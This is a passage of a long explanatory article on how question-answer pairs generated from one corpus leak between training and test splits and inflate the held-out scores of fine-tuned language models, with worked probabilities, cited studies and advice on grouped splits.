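# Overlap between training and test questions generated from one corpus: how it inflates the scores of fine-tuned language models, and how to build independent test sets

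## What is a held-out score supposed to tell us about a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, the base model, on a smaller set of examples from a particular field or task. A hospital, for example, might take a base model that Meta has trained on an enormous amount of general text and train it further on the hospital's own material. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the output the model should give. For a model that answers questions, an example is a question-answer pair, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" with the answer "Canberra". The training software compares the model's prediction with the recorded answer and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the recorded answer more likely.

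Fine-tuning often takes thousands of such pairs, and having experts write them is expensive. Many teams therefore have another language model (the generator) write them from a collection of documents (the corpus). The document a pair is based on is its source document. *Easy Dataset* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that guides users through the whole process without programming. The tool had more than 9,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub when the paper was written.

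A team that has fine-tuned a model wants to know how well it will do on questions it wasn't trained on. The score on the training questions doesn't show this, because training has fitted the model to those questions. The standard remedy is to divide the data into three sets. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) explains their roles. The team uses the training set to fit the model's parameters, and the validation set to guide choices such as how long to train and with what settings. It leaves the test set untouched until it has made all of those choices, then uses it to score the finished model. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

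A model's held-out score is its score on questions that the team did not itself use in training. A question counts as held out no matter how closely it resembles a training question.

### From documents to a score

A team first collects documents, converts them to plain text and cuts each one into chunks. *ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025), which fine-tuned models on the literature of electrocardiography (the recording of the heart's electrical activity), converted PDF files and removed author details, tables of contents, references and acknowledgements. It then cut the text by chapter, allowing chunks of up to 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Chunk sizes vary widely between studies. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) used chunks of 512 tokens, with neighbouring chunks sharing 128.

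The generator then receives a chunk, or a whole short document, with an instruction to write questions about it, nearly always more than one. *AccurateRAG* (2025) asks for several simple and complex questions on different aspects of each chunk. In *Automatic Dataset Generation for Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Tasks* (2025), the generator wrote up to ten questions for each of 11,960 IBM support documents, producing about 55,000 question-answer pairs, an average of 4.6 per document. The model may write the answers in the same pass or in a second one, in which it receives each question with its source text.

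Some of these pairs are bad, so the team filters them. *AccurateRAG* drops any question that a model cannot answer from the chunk. *pdfQA* (Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) was stricter and kept only 1,982 of the 7,655 pairs that GPT-4.1 wrote for a test collection. It removed a fifth for poor quality, then two-thirds of the rest because a small model could answer them when given the document. These filters check each pair by itself or against its source, but they do not compare pairs with each other, so several good pairs can still ask for the same fact. *AttackQA* (Krishna, 2024), a question set on cyberattacks, did remove repeated questions, but that step would miss reworded ones.

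The final steps are to shuffle and split the pairs, train the model and score it. Krishna assigned 90% of 25,335 pairs to training and 10% to evaluation by uniform random sampling. This is a question-level split, meaning each question is assigned at random, regardless of its source document. Ahrens and colleagues split their pairs 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets "per file", which seems to mean that each file supplied questions to all three.

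Here is an invented case of the same kind, which later sections also use. A team has 500 articles on fruit growing and generates 10 question-answer pairs from each, 5,000 in all. The team shuffles the pairs, sets 10% aside at random for testing, and fine-tunes a model on the other 4,500. Almost every article that supplies a test question also supplies training questions. The test is closed-book, meaning that the prompt doesn't include the source text, as it would in an open-book test. The model answers 375 of the 500 test questions correctly, for a held-out score of 75%. The team wants to offer the model to fruit growers, who will ask about the whole subject, including many things that none of the 500 articles mentions. Can the team tell them to expect correct answers to 75% of their questions?

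### Why the score can be an estimate, and when it is not

Let *p* be the probability that the model correctly answers a question picked at random from all those that growers will ask. Nobody can observe *p* directly, since most of the questions lie in the future. But the team can mark each of *n* test questions 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it does not, and take the average:

*score* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*

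If the test questions are a random sample of what growers will ask, and training has given the model no special help with them, then each mark has an expected value of *p*, and so does the average. A particular score may be a little above or below *p* by chance, but it has no tendency to be too high, which is the reason for testing on held-out questions.

The argument requires test questions that represent the questions the model will face and are independent of the training data. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, makes these the first two rules of model validation and connects them, because how independent the test data must be depends on the real-life use that the score should predict.

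Independence is easy to mistake for something weaker. Suppose one article advises growers to leave the tape on a newly grafted apple tree for six weeks. The generator writes two questions from that sentence:

- "How long should the tape stay on an apple tree after grafting?"
- "When can a grower take the tape off a newly grafted apple tree?"

The first lands in the training set and the second in the test set. A search for identical questions does not match them, but a model that has memorised "six weeks" for the first can answer the second without knowing anything else about grafting. The two are semantic duplicates, meaning that they ask for the same thing in different words, so learning one is enough to answer the other. Near-duplicates, by contrast, differ only by a few words or by formatting. Memorising "six weeks" does not help the model tell a grower how to graft a pear onto quince.

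Overlap is text, facts or questions that occur in both the training and test data, in the same or different words. It is leakage when it lets a model score well without the ability the test should measure, and inflation is the amount by which leakage raises the score. Suppose the model would correctly answer 60% of growers' questions. If half the test questions repeat or reword a training question, and the model gets 90% of those right and 60% of the others, its expected score is 75%. This would match the score the team in the example saw, but 15 points of it would be inflation.

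A larger test set would not help, nor would a fresh shuffle. Baygin and colleagues point out that repeated random splits can give similar but wrong scores each time because every split leaves related data in both the training and test sets. They write, "A stored row is not necessarily an independent unit." They give the example of 600 short stretches of brain recording from 30 people, which count as 30 independent units for a claim about new people. Similarly, the 5,000 fruit-growing pairs count as at most 500 units for a claim about new articles, and fewer if the articles repeat one another.

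Generated questions are especially exposed to this because they are written before the data is split. Camacho observes that when a team divides a single block of data, the test part is independent only of what the team does afterwards, not of the process that produced the data. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a review of leakage in machine learning, uses the term "synthesis leakage" for cases in which a training item and an evaluation item derive from the same part of the original data. Its two examples are oversampling, which invents extra data points between real ones, and undersampling, which replaces clusters of real points with their centres, when either is used to even out class sizes before the split. The definition also fits a generator that writes ten questions from one article.

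A question-level split can still be valid, depending on how the score will be used. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a widely used archive of time-series datasets, found that in 41 of 128 datasets the test set was not independent of the training set. In 17 of these, test series were exact copies of training series. In the other 24, the training and test series shared sources, such as several recordings of one subject, and whether that was a problem depended on the task. A test of whether a system can classify new subjects must keep all recordings of each subject on one side of the split, while a test of whether it can re-identify a known subject needs new recordings of that subject.

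Anyone testing a fine-tuned language model faces the same choice. Krishna deliberately kept every document in the training set because the intended users would ask a chatbot new questions about a knowledge base it already knew. The training documents are the right test material for that purpose. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pairs from five recent financial reports and tested it on 100 questions derived from the same reports. Fine-tuning raised the score from 3.2 to 57.0 when they used their plainer method of generating pairs. This is good evidence that the model learned the contents of those five reports, but no evidence of how well it would answer questions about any other report.

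In the growers' case, by contrast, the team wants to predict performance beyond its 500 articles, so it needs either a grouped split or a separate-corpus test. A grouped split puts all the questions from one document, or from a family of related documents, on the same side of the split. A separate-corpus test takes its questions from a different collection. Some teams already use grouped splits. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), which covers German law, keeps all the questions from one section of a statute together. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* splits by document and automatically checks that no document contributes questions to more than one set.

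Test questions that are independent of the training data may still not represent real questions. Ahrens and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions generated from their own corpus and left out of training. The larger model scored 92.0%, against 88.2% for its base model. A cardiologist also wrote 40 questions that were more complex, and on these the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than their base models. The researchers blame a lack of variety and complexity in the generated training data, and the cardiologist's questions were harder to read. Shared source text may also have helped the fine-tuned models on the generated questions. The study was not designed to separate these two explanations, but a team that used only the generated questions would have expected an improvement that did not appear on the cardiologist's questions.

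A fine-tuning team creates the overlap between training and test questions itself, when it generates question-answer pairs from one corpus and splits them into two sets. In the better-known kind of contamination, questions from a public benchmark, or the web pages they are based on, enter the text on which a developer pretrains a base model. That happens before the fine-tuning team receives the model, and the team has little control over it.

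### A leaking validation set

Leakage in the test set distorts a number. Leakage in the validation set can also leave the team with a worse model.

During fine-tuning, the software periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the team usually keeps the one that does best on the validation set. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of when to stop training, notes that the validation signal in effect determines which model is kept. Krishna used 10% of the training pairs as a validation set, to avoid choosing a checkpoint that had fitted the training set too closely. Ahrens and colleagues stopped after two passes through their data, when the loss (a measure of error) on the validation set had begun to rise and accuracy on generated multiple-choice questions had levelled off.

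Suppose the fruit-growing team takes its validation questions at random from the 4,500 training pairs. With each further pass over the remaining pairs, the model becomes surer of what particular articles state. The validation questions come from the same articles, so validation accuracy can keep rising after the model has stopped getting better at fruit growing in general, or has begun to get worse. The team then keeps a checkpoint from too late in the run. It can also choose too many passes or too high a learning rate. *Don't Push the Button!* describes a similar failure, in which information shared between the training and validation sets leads early stopping to select a model that is not the best one on unseen data.

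A validation score is somewhat optimistic once a team has used it to pick a winner, because luck accounts for part of the winner's lead. *BRIDGE* (2026), on the approval of updates to clinical models, lists leakage between related records as a second source of optimism. The validation set therefore needs the same separation from the training data as the test set. If only the test set is separated, the final score will be sound for the checkpoint the team kept, but the team may already have discarded a better one.

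## How does generating questions from one corpus put the same text on both sides of the split?

Two questions generated from one corpus can overlap because they come from the same sentence in one document, because they come from two documents that contain the same sentence, or because the generator wrote the same question about documents with no sentence in common. Keeping all of a document's questions on one side of the split prevents the first kind of overlap between training and test questions, but not the other two.

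### The odds under a random split

Suppose that every document supplied *k* questions and that the team sends each question to the test set with probability *t*, independently of the others. Take any test question. Its document supplied *k* − 1 others, and the chance that all of those also went to the test set is *t*ᵏ⁻¹. Otherwise at least one of them is in the training set, so:

*P*(a test question has a training question from its own document) = 1 − *t*ᵏ⁻¹

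Documents need a separate calculation. All *k* questions from a document go to the test set with probability *t*ᵏ, and all go to the training set with probability (1 − *t*)ᵏ. In every other case the document supplies questions to both:

*share of documents on both sides* = 1 − *t*ᵏ − (1 − *t*)ᵏ

In the fruit-growing example, *k* is 10 and *t* is 0.1. Only about one test question in a billion would have no training question from its own article, and the average test question has 8.1 such questions. The second formula gives 65%, so about 326 of the 500 articles supply at least one test question. All ten questions from each of the other 174 went to training, so those articles play no part in the test and don't reduce its overlap with the training set.

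Generating fewer questions per document reduces the overlap less than one might expect. With two questions per document and 20% of questions in the test set, only 32% of documents have questions on both sides of the split, but 80% of test questions still have a training question from the same document.

| Questions per document (*k*) | Test fraction (*t*) | Test questions with a training question from the same document | Documents on both sides |
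|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 80% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 99.99% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1 | practically all | 65% |
| 10 | 0.2 | practically all | 89% |
| 200 | 0.1 | practically all | practically all |

A smaller test set makes the first percentage worse because the other questions from the same document are more likely to go to training. Shuffling the 5,000 pairs and setting aside exactly 500, instead of randomly assigning each pair separately, gives almost the same figures.

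In real projects, the number of questions per document covers the table's whole range and goes beyond it. The IBM support documents averaged 4.6 questions each. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) kept 200 generated questions for each of four Indian government documents, and *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) collected up to 1,000 per document, all from a summary of the document. Where the number varies within a corpus, the documents with many questions supply most of the test set. If half the documents supply one question each and half supply nine each, 90% of test questions come from the second half, and nearly all of those have a training question from the same document.

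The formulas count shared documents rather than shared answers, and two questions about one article on pears may have nothing in common except the article. How much a training question reveals about the answer to a test question depends on how often the generator writes questions from the same passage.

### Repetition inside one document

Suppose an article states that Conference pears keep until March at −1 °C. The generator might produce the questions "At what temperature should a grower store Conference pears?" and "How long do Conference pears keep at −1 °C?" If the first is in the test set and the second is in the training set, the training question contains the answer to the test question. The two are not semantic duplicates, because they have different answers.

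Question generators return to the same passages. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) had two sizes of Qwen3 write questions and other requests about three document collections, using five types of prompt. A model then picked out the text that supported each question or request. Coverage of the documents rose quickly and then levelled off, and later items mostly reused text that earlier ones had covered. Within a single type of prompt, much of the text supported either no items or many.

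Varying the prompt helped only partly. For one of the three collections, a single research paper, any two prompt types shared 55% to 68% of the text that either used. Some overlap was unavoidable, because the roughly 4,000 items generated from the paper covered about 93% of it. But at that coverage, if the five prompt types had chosen text independently and in equal amounts, any two would have overlapped by about 26%. On the two larger collections, the overlap was 39% to 46%.

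Layout also affects which passages the questions draw on. Alimaskina and colleagues picked inconspicuous paragraphs and put a banner above each one labelling it the most important passage. The share of questions that drew on the chosen paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, though its content was unchanged. In an article on apple scab, a table of spraying dates might therefore supply four of the ten questions.

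Some generators receive more than one passage at a time, which makes overlap harder to detect. For each pair, Schimanski and colleagues chose a random paragraph and added 5 to 15 others that were either close to it in the document or similar in meaning. Two pairs that started from neighbouring paragraphs could be generated from almost the same text, even though their recorded starting paragraphs would differ.

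Overlapping chunks have a similar effect. If the sentence "Thin plums in early June" ends one chunk and also starts the next, the generator can write a question about thinning plums from each. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* uses chunks of 512 tokens that share 128 with each neighbour. A new chunk therefore begins every 384 tokens, and a third of a long document's text appears in two chunks. A team that keeps each chunk's questions together but assigns the chunks at random will still put some sentences on both sides of the split.

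The team can also add repetition of its own. Many training methods restate facts in several forms because this helps a model memorise them. Suppose the team has a model reword each of its 5,000 questions three times, then shuffles all 20,000 and sets 10% aside. "When should I thin plums?" may go to training and "What is the right time for thinning plums?" to the test. Using the first formula, with four versions of a question in place of *k* questions from a document, 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% of test questions have another version in training. This is worse than sharing a document, because every version has the same answer. The team can avoid this overlap by splitting first and rewording only the training questions.

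### The same fact in several documents

Now suppose a research station announces a pear rootstock that keeps trees below three metres, and five magazines in the corpus report it, each with its own wording and headline. The team keeps all the questions from each article together and puts 10% of articles in the test set. If one of the five goes to the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in training is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. With only two articles, it would be 90%. This is the same calculation as for questions from one document, applied to articles that report the same fact.

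Exact copies are common in raw web text. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that removing exact copies eliminated 66% of the input documents. Removing near-duplicates then cut the remaining 12.7 billion documents to 9.8 billion, and a further step stripped out repeated boilerplate.

The amount of repeated text varies greatly between corpora. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), deduplication removed 22.4% of the 5.82 million documents in an Armenian web corpus as near-duplicates, but only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler. The paper attributes the Armenian figure to the country's news publishing. The share of Armenian documents that had a near-duplicate was higher than 22.4%, because deduplication keeps one document from each group. It would have been 44.8% if every group had been a pair. Scanned library collections repeat material too. *Wieszcz-XIX*,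 a project on old Polish texts, found the same newspaper issues under several catalogue identifiers. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that exact copies made up only 0.16% of 22.2 million passages from six academic collections, whose curators had already removed duplicates.

Boilerplate can put the same text on both sides of the split even when the documents around it are entirely different. Every article on a growers' website might end with the same advice to wait seven days between spraying and harvest, and the generator might write a question about it each time. Alimaskina and colleagues tested an extreme version by scattering copies of a block of leftover web code, full of names and numbers, through their documents. For several combinations of generator and prompt, between 55% and 94% of the generated items drew on that block. They had designed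 the block to stand out, so a plain closing paragraph would probably lead to far fewer questions.

All these counts leave out documents that state one fact in different words, like the five magazine articles. The *FictionalQA* (2025) dataset includes such documents by design. Each of its invented events has a sheet of facts, and a model writes several documents about the event in different styles, then questions from each document. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) used the dataset to give models up to five different documents per question, and GPT-4o could produce the answer from any one of them alone. Splitting those documents between training and test would put the answer on both sides.

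Bommarito (2026) measured how often this happens in *SHELF*, a library cataloguing benchmark. Language models wrote its documents from briefs that specify a subject, genre, topics, audience, style, region and length. In a pilot, eight models wrote a document for each of 600 briefs. Assigning each document separately put documents from 598 of the 600 briefs on both sides of the split, while grouping the documents by brief left no brief on both sides.

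Splitting by document was not enough because each brief had eight versions, which could land in different sets. The versions had different authors and wording, but they shared the subject, genre and topics that models have to identify in SHELF's tasks. The result is about what random assignment would produce. The later documents in the released dataset are divided 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. Assigning eight versions of a brief at random in those proportions would put them in more than one set with probability 1 − 0.6⁸ − 0.2⁸ − 0.2⁸, or 98%.

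Bommarito could run this check because each document carried an identifier for its brief. The released dataset also contains 42,532 older documents without these identifiers, and nobody can test whether versions of one brief among them are on both sides of the split. FictionalQA's question identifiers include the event, the document and the question, so the same kind of check is possible. Magazine articles have no such label, so a team that collects them has to work out which ones report the same announcement.

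### Generators that repeat themselves

A generator can produce the same question-answer pair from documents that have little in common. Suppose articles on apples, cherries and quinces each mention cleaning tools in passing. From each one, the generator might write "Why should growers disinfect their pruning shears?" with the answer "To avoid spreading disease." It repeats the pair because it handles each document in a separate call, without access to its earlier questions. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses the term "cross-batch mode collapse" for the gradual loss of variety when a model receives repeated prompts without access to its earlier output.

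In the largest measurement, *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) analysed text that Llama 3.3 70B generated when extracting information from 167,034 patient case reports. They counted a piece of text as a duplicate if identical text had already occurred anywhere in the output. In the questions and answers about patients' risks, duplicates made up 51.3% of all tokens. Most of the rest was identifiers and other metadata. Excluding these, about 94% of the text was duplicated. In a larger set of question-answer pairs with written reasoning, the corresponding figure was 59%.

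These shares count repeated answers, explanations and names of conditions as well as questions, and they include repeats within one patient's record. They also come from a single system with a rigid output format. The same system wrote one free-form summary per patient, and duplicates made up 0.0005% of that text, so the amount of repetition depends heavily on what the team asks the system to write. On the other hand, the count misses reworded repeats. When Lazem and Teahan also looked for near-duplicates in a sample of 76,400 generated strings, the share they counted as unique fell only from 57.8% to 56.3%. They conclude that the repetition is mostly word for word, but their test compares wording and would not detect a true paraphrase.

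Two other projects counted how many of their generated questions were distinct. *ExpertGenQA* (2025), which covers specialised technical fields, obtained 7,140 unique questions from 17,622 calls to GPT-4o, or 41%. A plainer prompt with ten example questions yielded 3,658 unique questions. The researchers drew five samples from each input, so many of the discarded questions probably repeated others about the same passage. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), several models wrote 420 questions without any source documents. Seven were about how to change a flat tyre, and a human reviewer reduced the set to 346 distinct tasks.

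How often sentences repeat also depends on the generator. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), 37% of the 700,000 Chichewa sentences written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were unique, compared with 86% of the 530,400 written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The unique share fell as the number of requests grew, so a small trial run will overstate how varied a generator's output will be at full scale.

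Some projects report almost no repetition. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) found near-duplicates in less than 0.002% of 159.6 million generated science and engineering documents. That check compares the wording of whole documents, so it would miss a question or fact that recurs in otherwise different texts. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset on human values, provides better evidence that a generator can avoid repetition. Its developers measured similarity in meaning within 150,070 pairs of questions that a model had written for people with similar backgrounds and values. Only 3.3% of pairs scored above 0.75, and two questions they inspected at about that level shared only a broad theme.

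Still, a low rate of duplicates among pairs of questions can mean a lot of overlap, because each test question could match any of thousands of training questions. If one in every 1,000 pairs of fruit-growing questions asked for the same thing, the average test question would have 4.5 semantic duplicates among the 4,500 training questions.

Teams can show the generator its earlier questions to prevent repeats, but they may do this only within part of the corpus. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) adds the questions already accepted from a chapter to the prompt and tells the model not to write more that test the same concept or need the same reasoning. A filter then removes similar questions from that chapter. Neither step compares questions across chapters, so a question generated from two different chapters would stay in the benchmark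 twice.

### Shared entities and templates

Two questions that ask for different things can still be loosely connected by a shared entity or template. "Which bacterium causes fire blight?" and "Which fruit trees does fire blight attack?" share the entity fire blight. "In what year did growers first sell the Bramley apple?" and the same question about the Gala apple share a template.

Templates can account for much of a question set. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examined R-Zero, a method that trains a language model on mathematics problems written by another copy of the model. In a sample of 200 problems, the three most common types made up 59.5%. Problems of the same type shared a structure but differed in wording, notation or numbers. R-Zero penalizes repetition by grouping problems with similar wording, but this grouping scattered the most common type across 22 groups. People also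 write templated questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that people wrote for OpenAI, contained 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

Whether a shared template is leakage depends on the ability the test should measure. The founding date of one Colombian town doesn't reveal that of another, although a model could learn which centuries are likely. A shared mathematics template helps much more, because a model can learn the method from one problem and apply it to the next. This is legitimate if the test is meant to measure skill at that type of problem, but not if it is meant to measure general mathematical ability, since a model could earn more than half the marks by mastering three types of problem.

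## How does a model turn that overlap into a higher score?

Overlap raises a score only if the model learns something from the training questions that earns marks on the test questions. This can happen in four ways, listed here from the most direct to the least:

- The model recalls a training question and its answer when the test asks for the same thing again, perhaps in other words.
- The question is new to it, but it chooses an answer that it saw in training. If "fire blight" was the answer to a dozen training questions about diseases, it is a good guess for a test question about a disease.
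- It uses a fact or an association that it learned from another question about the same document. A training question about how long Conference pears keep at −1 °C gives away the temperature at which to store them.
- It learns regularities that run through the whole question set and help on the set's unseen questions, but not elsewhere. If all 500 articles come from English growers, the answer to most questions about when to pick apples is September or October. A model that has learned this will do well on varieties it has never met, and badly for growers in New Zealand, where the harvest starts in February.

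### Recalled questions and reused answers

Splitting data by question caused problems well before language models wrote the questions. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined three popular sets of factual questions. Natural Questions and WebQuestions contain questions that people typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA comes from trivia websites. The standard version of each is split at random by question and contains no exact duplicates.

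The researchers first compared answers automatically. Between 58% and 72% of test questions had an answer that also occurred in the training set. Software could not reliably find reworded questions, so three annotators took 1,000 test questions from each dataset and compared each one with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. Of these test questions, 28% to 34% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. In Natural Questions, each of these questions had 2.8 such paraphrases on average. In 81 out of 100 paraphrase pairs, the two questions differed by only one or two words, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

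Lewis and colleagues then scored several models separately on test questions that had a paraphrase in the training data, those that shared only an answer with it, and those that shared neither. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions test questions that each of three models answered correctly. FiD is an open-book model that retrieves 100 Wikipedia documents for each question. T5-11B and the much smaller BART are closed-book models, fine-tuned directly on question-answer pairs.

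| Model | All test questions | Paraphrase in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

BART correctly answered two-thirds of the test questions that had a paraphrase in the training set, but fewer than one in a hundred of those whose answers did not appear there. It did somewhat better on new questions when their answers had appeared in training. FiD's accuracy fell less because it could retrieve passages containing relevant information.

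The score on a whole test set is the average of the scores on its parts, weighted by their size:

*score* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + …

Here each *w* is a part's share of the test questions and each *s* is the model's score on that part. In Natural Questions, 32.5% of test questions had a paraphrase in training and 63.6% had an answer that occurred there. That leaves 31.1% with only the answer in training and 36.4% with neither. For FiD:

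0.325 × 71.3 + 0.311 × 48.3 + 0.364 × 34.5 ≈ 51

The reported total is 51.4. The same calculation gives 35 for T5-11B and 25 for BART, each about a point below the reported total. The shares are only estimates. The 32.5% comes from 1,000 of the 3,610 test questions, so it could be off by two or three points. A share of 35% would reproduce all three totals to within half a point.

By this calculation, 22 of BART's 25 points come from test questions that paraphrase training questions, compared with 23 of FiD's 51. The mix of questions can therefore change how models compare. T5-11B trails FiD by 15 points on Natural Questions but beats it on the paraphrased questions. If 80% of test questions had a paraphrase in training and the rest were evenly divided, both models would score about 65, and a team choosing between a closed-book model and one that looks things up could pick the wrong one.

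The groups differ in more than overlap, so the gaps between the columns don't measure inflation. Questions that many people ask are likely to appear in both the training and test sets, and they tend to be about well-known things that a model has already read a lot about. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are rarer among the questions with no overlap. Measuring inflation would require scoring the same questions with and without their paraphrases in the training set.

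BART also struggled on a dataset with less overlap, according to a survey, *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021). The dataset was SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) adapted for closed-book use, partly because its training and test questions overlapped much less than those of the other three datasets. These models are old and small. A current base model knows far more before fine-tuning and would answer many more of the non-overlapping questions, so recall would raise its score less.

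Even BART can do more than recall when it has a text to work from. Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023), in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, trained it on a mixture of question-answering datasets, with and without two extra datasets that teach simple numerical reasoning. They then looked only at test questions that BART was very unlikely to have memorised, because the questions had low similarity to every training question and shared no answer words with the closest one. Recall cannot easily explain gains on such questions, yet the extra training raised the score from 41.7 to 45.5 on DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, and from 41.9 to 52.6 on ROPES, which tests reasoning about a described situation.

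Memorising training questions can also lower a model's score. Hartill and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing near-duplicate training questions improved BART's results on test questions that had wording similar to theirs but different answers. If a model has memorised "six weeks" for the tape on a grafted apple tree, it may give the same answer for a plum tree that needs four weeks. Inflation is therefore the marks a model gains from overlap minus the marks it loses.

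### Facts from other questions about the same document

Two questions can have the same answer without resembling each other. One question in *FictionalQA*, the dataset of invented events, asks where a "Ring of Silence Protocol" had its first pilot test. Another asks where someone first built a sound-absorbing moat. Both are about the same event, and the answer to both is Lake Ypsilon. A model trained on the first question can answer the second if it has learned to connect the event with the lake.

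Models can learn a lot this way. *SPA* (2026), a study of how to teach a model the contents of documents, trained a model on text generated from a set of passages, then asked it 974 questions about them without access to the passages. The model answered 58.2% correctly when trained on five generated texts per passage, and more with 27. It may have known some of the answers before this training. Still, the fruit-growing team's training set contains about nine question-answer pairs from each article, a similar amount of practice on each source.

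In a contrasting case, the training data contained no information about the facts in the test. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of biology, with their identifiers. These are arbitrary codes, so learning one gives almost no clue to another. Of the 379 terms that were left out of training and that the model got wrong at the start, it learned to answer only 5.8% over 20 passes through the training data. For nearly all the terms it learned, the original model had occasionally produced the right code when sampled at random, so fine-tuning seems to have brought out knowledge the model already partly had.

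A large gain on arbitrary details such as codes, dates and names is therefore a sign that the answers, or something close to them, were in the training data. But a model can retain only a limited amount. The 2021 survey also reports that BART could not remember what it learned in fine-tuning when there were many training passages.

### Regularities of the question set

Scores can also rise on questions that share no facts with the training data. *FictionalQA* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two-thirds of its invented events, mixed with ordinary web text, and then tested the model on four-option multiple-choice questions about all the events. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about events in the training data, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about the other events. The gains were 13.4 and 12.9 points, so hardly any of the improvement depended on having read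 the facts. Training on web text alone produced no such improvement.

A flaw in the questions explains part of the gain. About a third of them accidentally included the phrase "Western and Eastern" among the options, and the model often preferred it before training. Of the 183 questions about unfamiliar events that the model got right only after training, it had previously picked this phrase for 54. After training on the documents, the model was better at rejecting an option that did not fit, which requires no knowledge of the event. The researchers also suspect that the documents about different events overlap more than intended, so the model may have learned some relevant facts from them.

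Regularities can help a model a lot on multiple-choice questions, because ruling out one or two options improves its chance of guessing correctly. They can help very little when the answer is a Gene Ontology code.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, show that a model can learn a rule that holds only within its question set. They took a relation that language models already know, such as which continent a place is on, and replaced each answer with a random animal, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then fine-tuned models on some of the places, pairing Paris with "crab", for example, without mentioning continents. When asked about Munich, which was not in the training data, the models could often answer "crab" because they used their existing knowledge to infer the grouping and apply the new labels.

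Of the 70 relations they tested, this worked better on those where a simple linear classifier could more reliably read the original answer from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. A test on Munich would count as held-out under any rule for splitting documents, but a good score on it would show only that the model had learned the experimenters' code. A generator's habits are less extreme, but a model can learn them in the same way.

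The form of a test is another regularity. A model may know how to solve a problem and still lose marks because it isn't used to the test's format. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied models that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematics from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On average, these models had outscored the base model by 27 points. Wang and Heckel then trained every model, including the base model, on the test itself. They used one question with its answer, then the remaining questions without answers, rewarding each model on these for agreeing with its own most common answer. After this training, the fine-tuned models' lead almost disappeared. The main exception, a model trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

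The researchers conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task. The practice may also have taught the base model some mathematics, so the experiment cannot fully separate familiarity from skill. But memorising particular questions does not explain the improvement, because after practice on half of a benchmark, the model scored nearly the same on both halves.

### Experiments that separate recall from regularities

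Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, designed an experiment to tell these effects apart. They fine-tuned a model on duplicates of the questions in one half of a benchmark, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. If the score rises only on the "seen" half, this suggests that the model is recalling particular questions. If the score on the "unseen" half rises as well, the model has learned something that the benchmark's questions have in common. If the score also rises on a related benchmark, used as a control, the model may have learned a more general skill. The researchers use the term "shallow generalization" for cases where both halves improve and the control does not.

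They used three benchmarks:

- MuSR consists of murder mysteries, which software generates from a tree of clues and deductions. To make semantic duplicates, the researchers generated new stories from the same tree, in some cases after changing branches that did not affect the solution. The control was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries.
- ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles about, for example, who lives in which house. For the duplicates, they reworded the clues, shuffled them or replaced the categories. The control was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.
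- MBPP consists of short programming tasks. The duplicates had reworded instructions and different working solutions. The control was HumanEval, another programming test.

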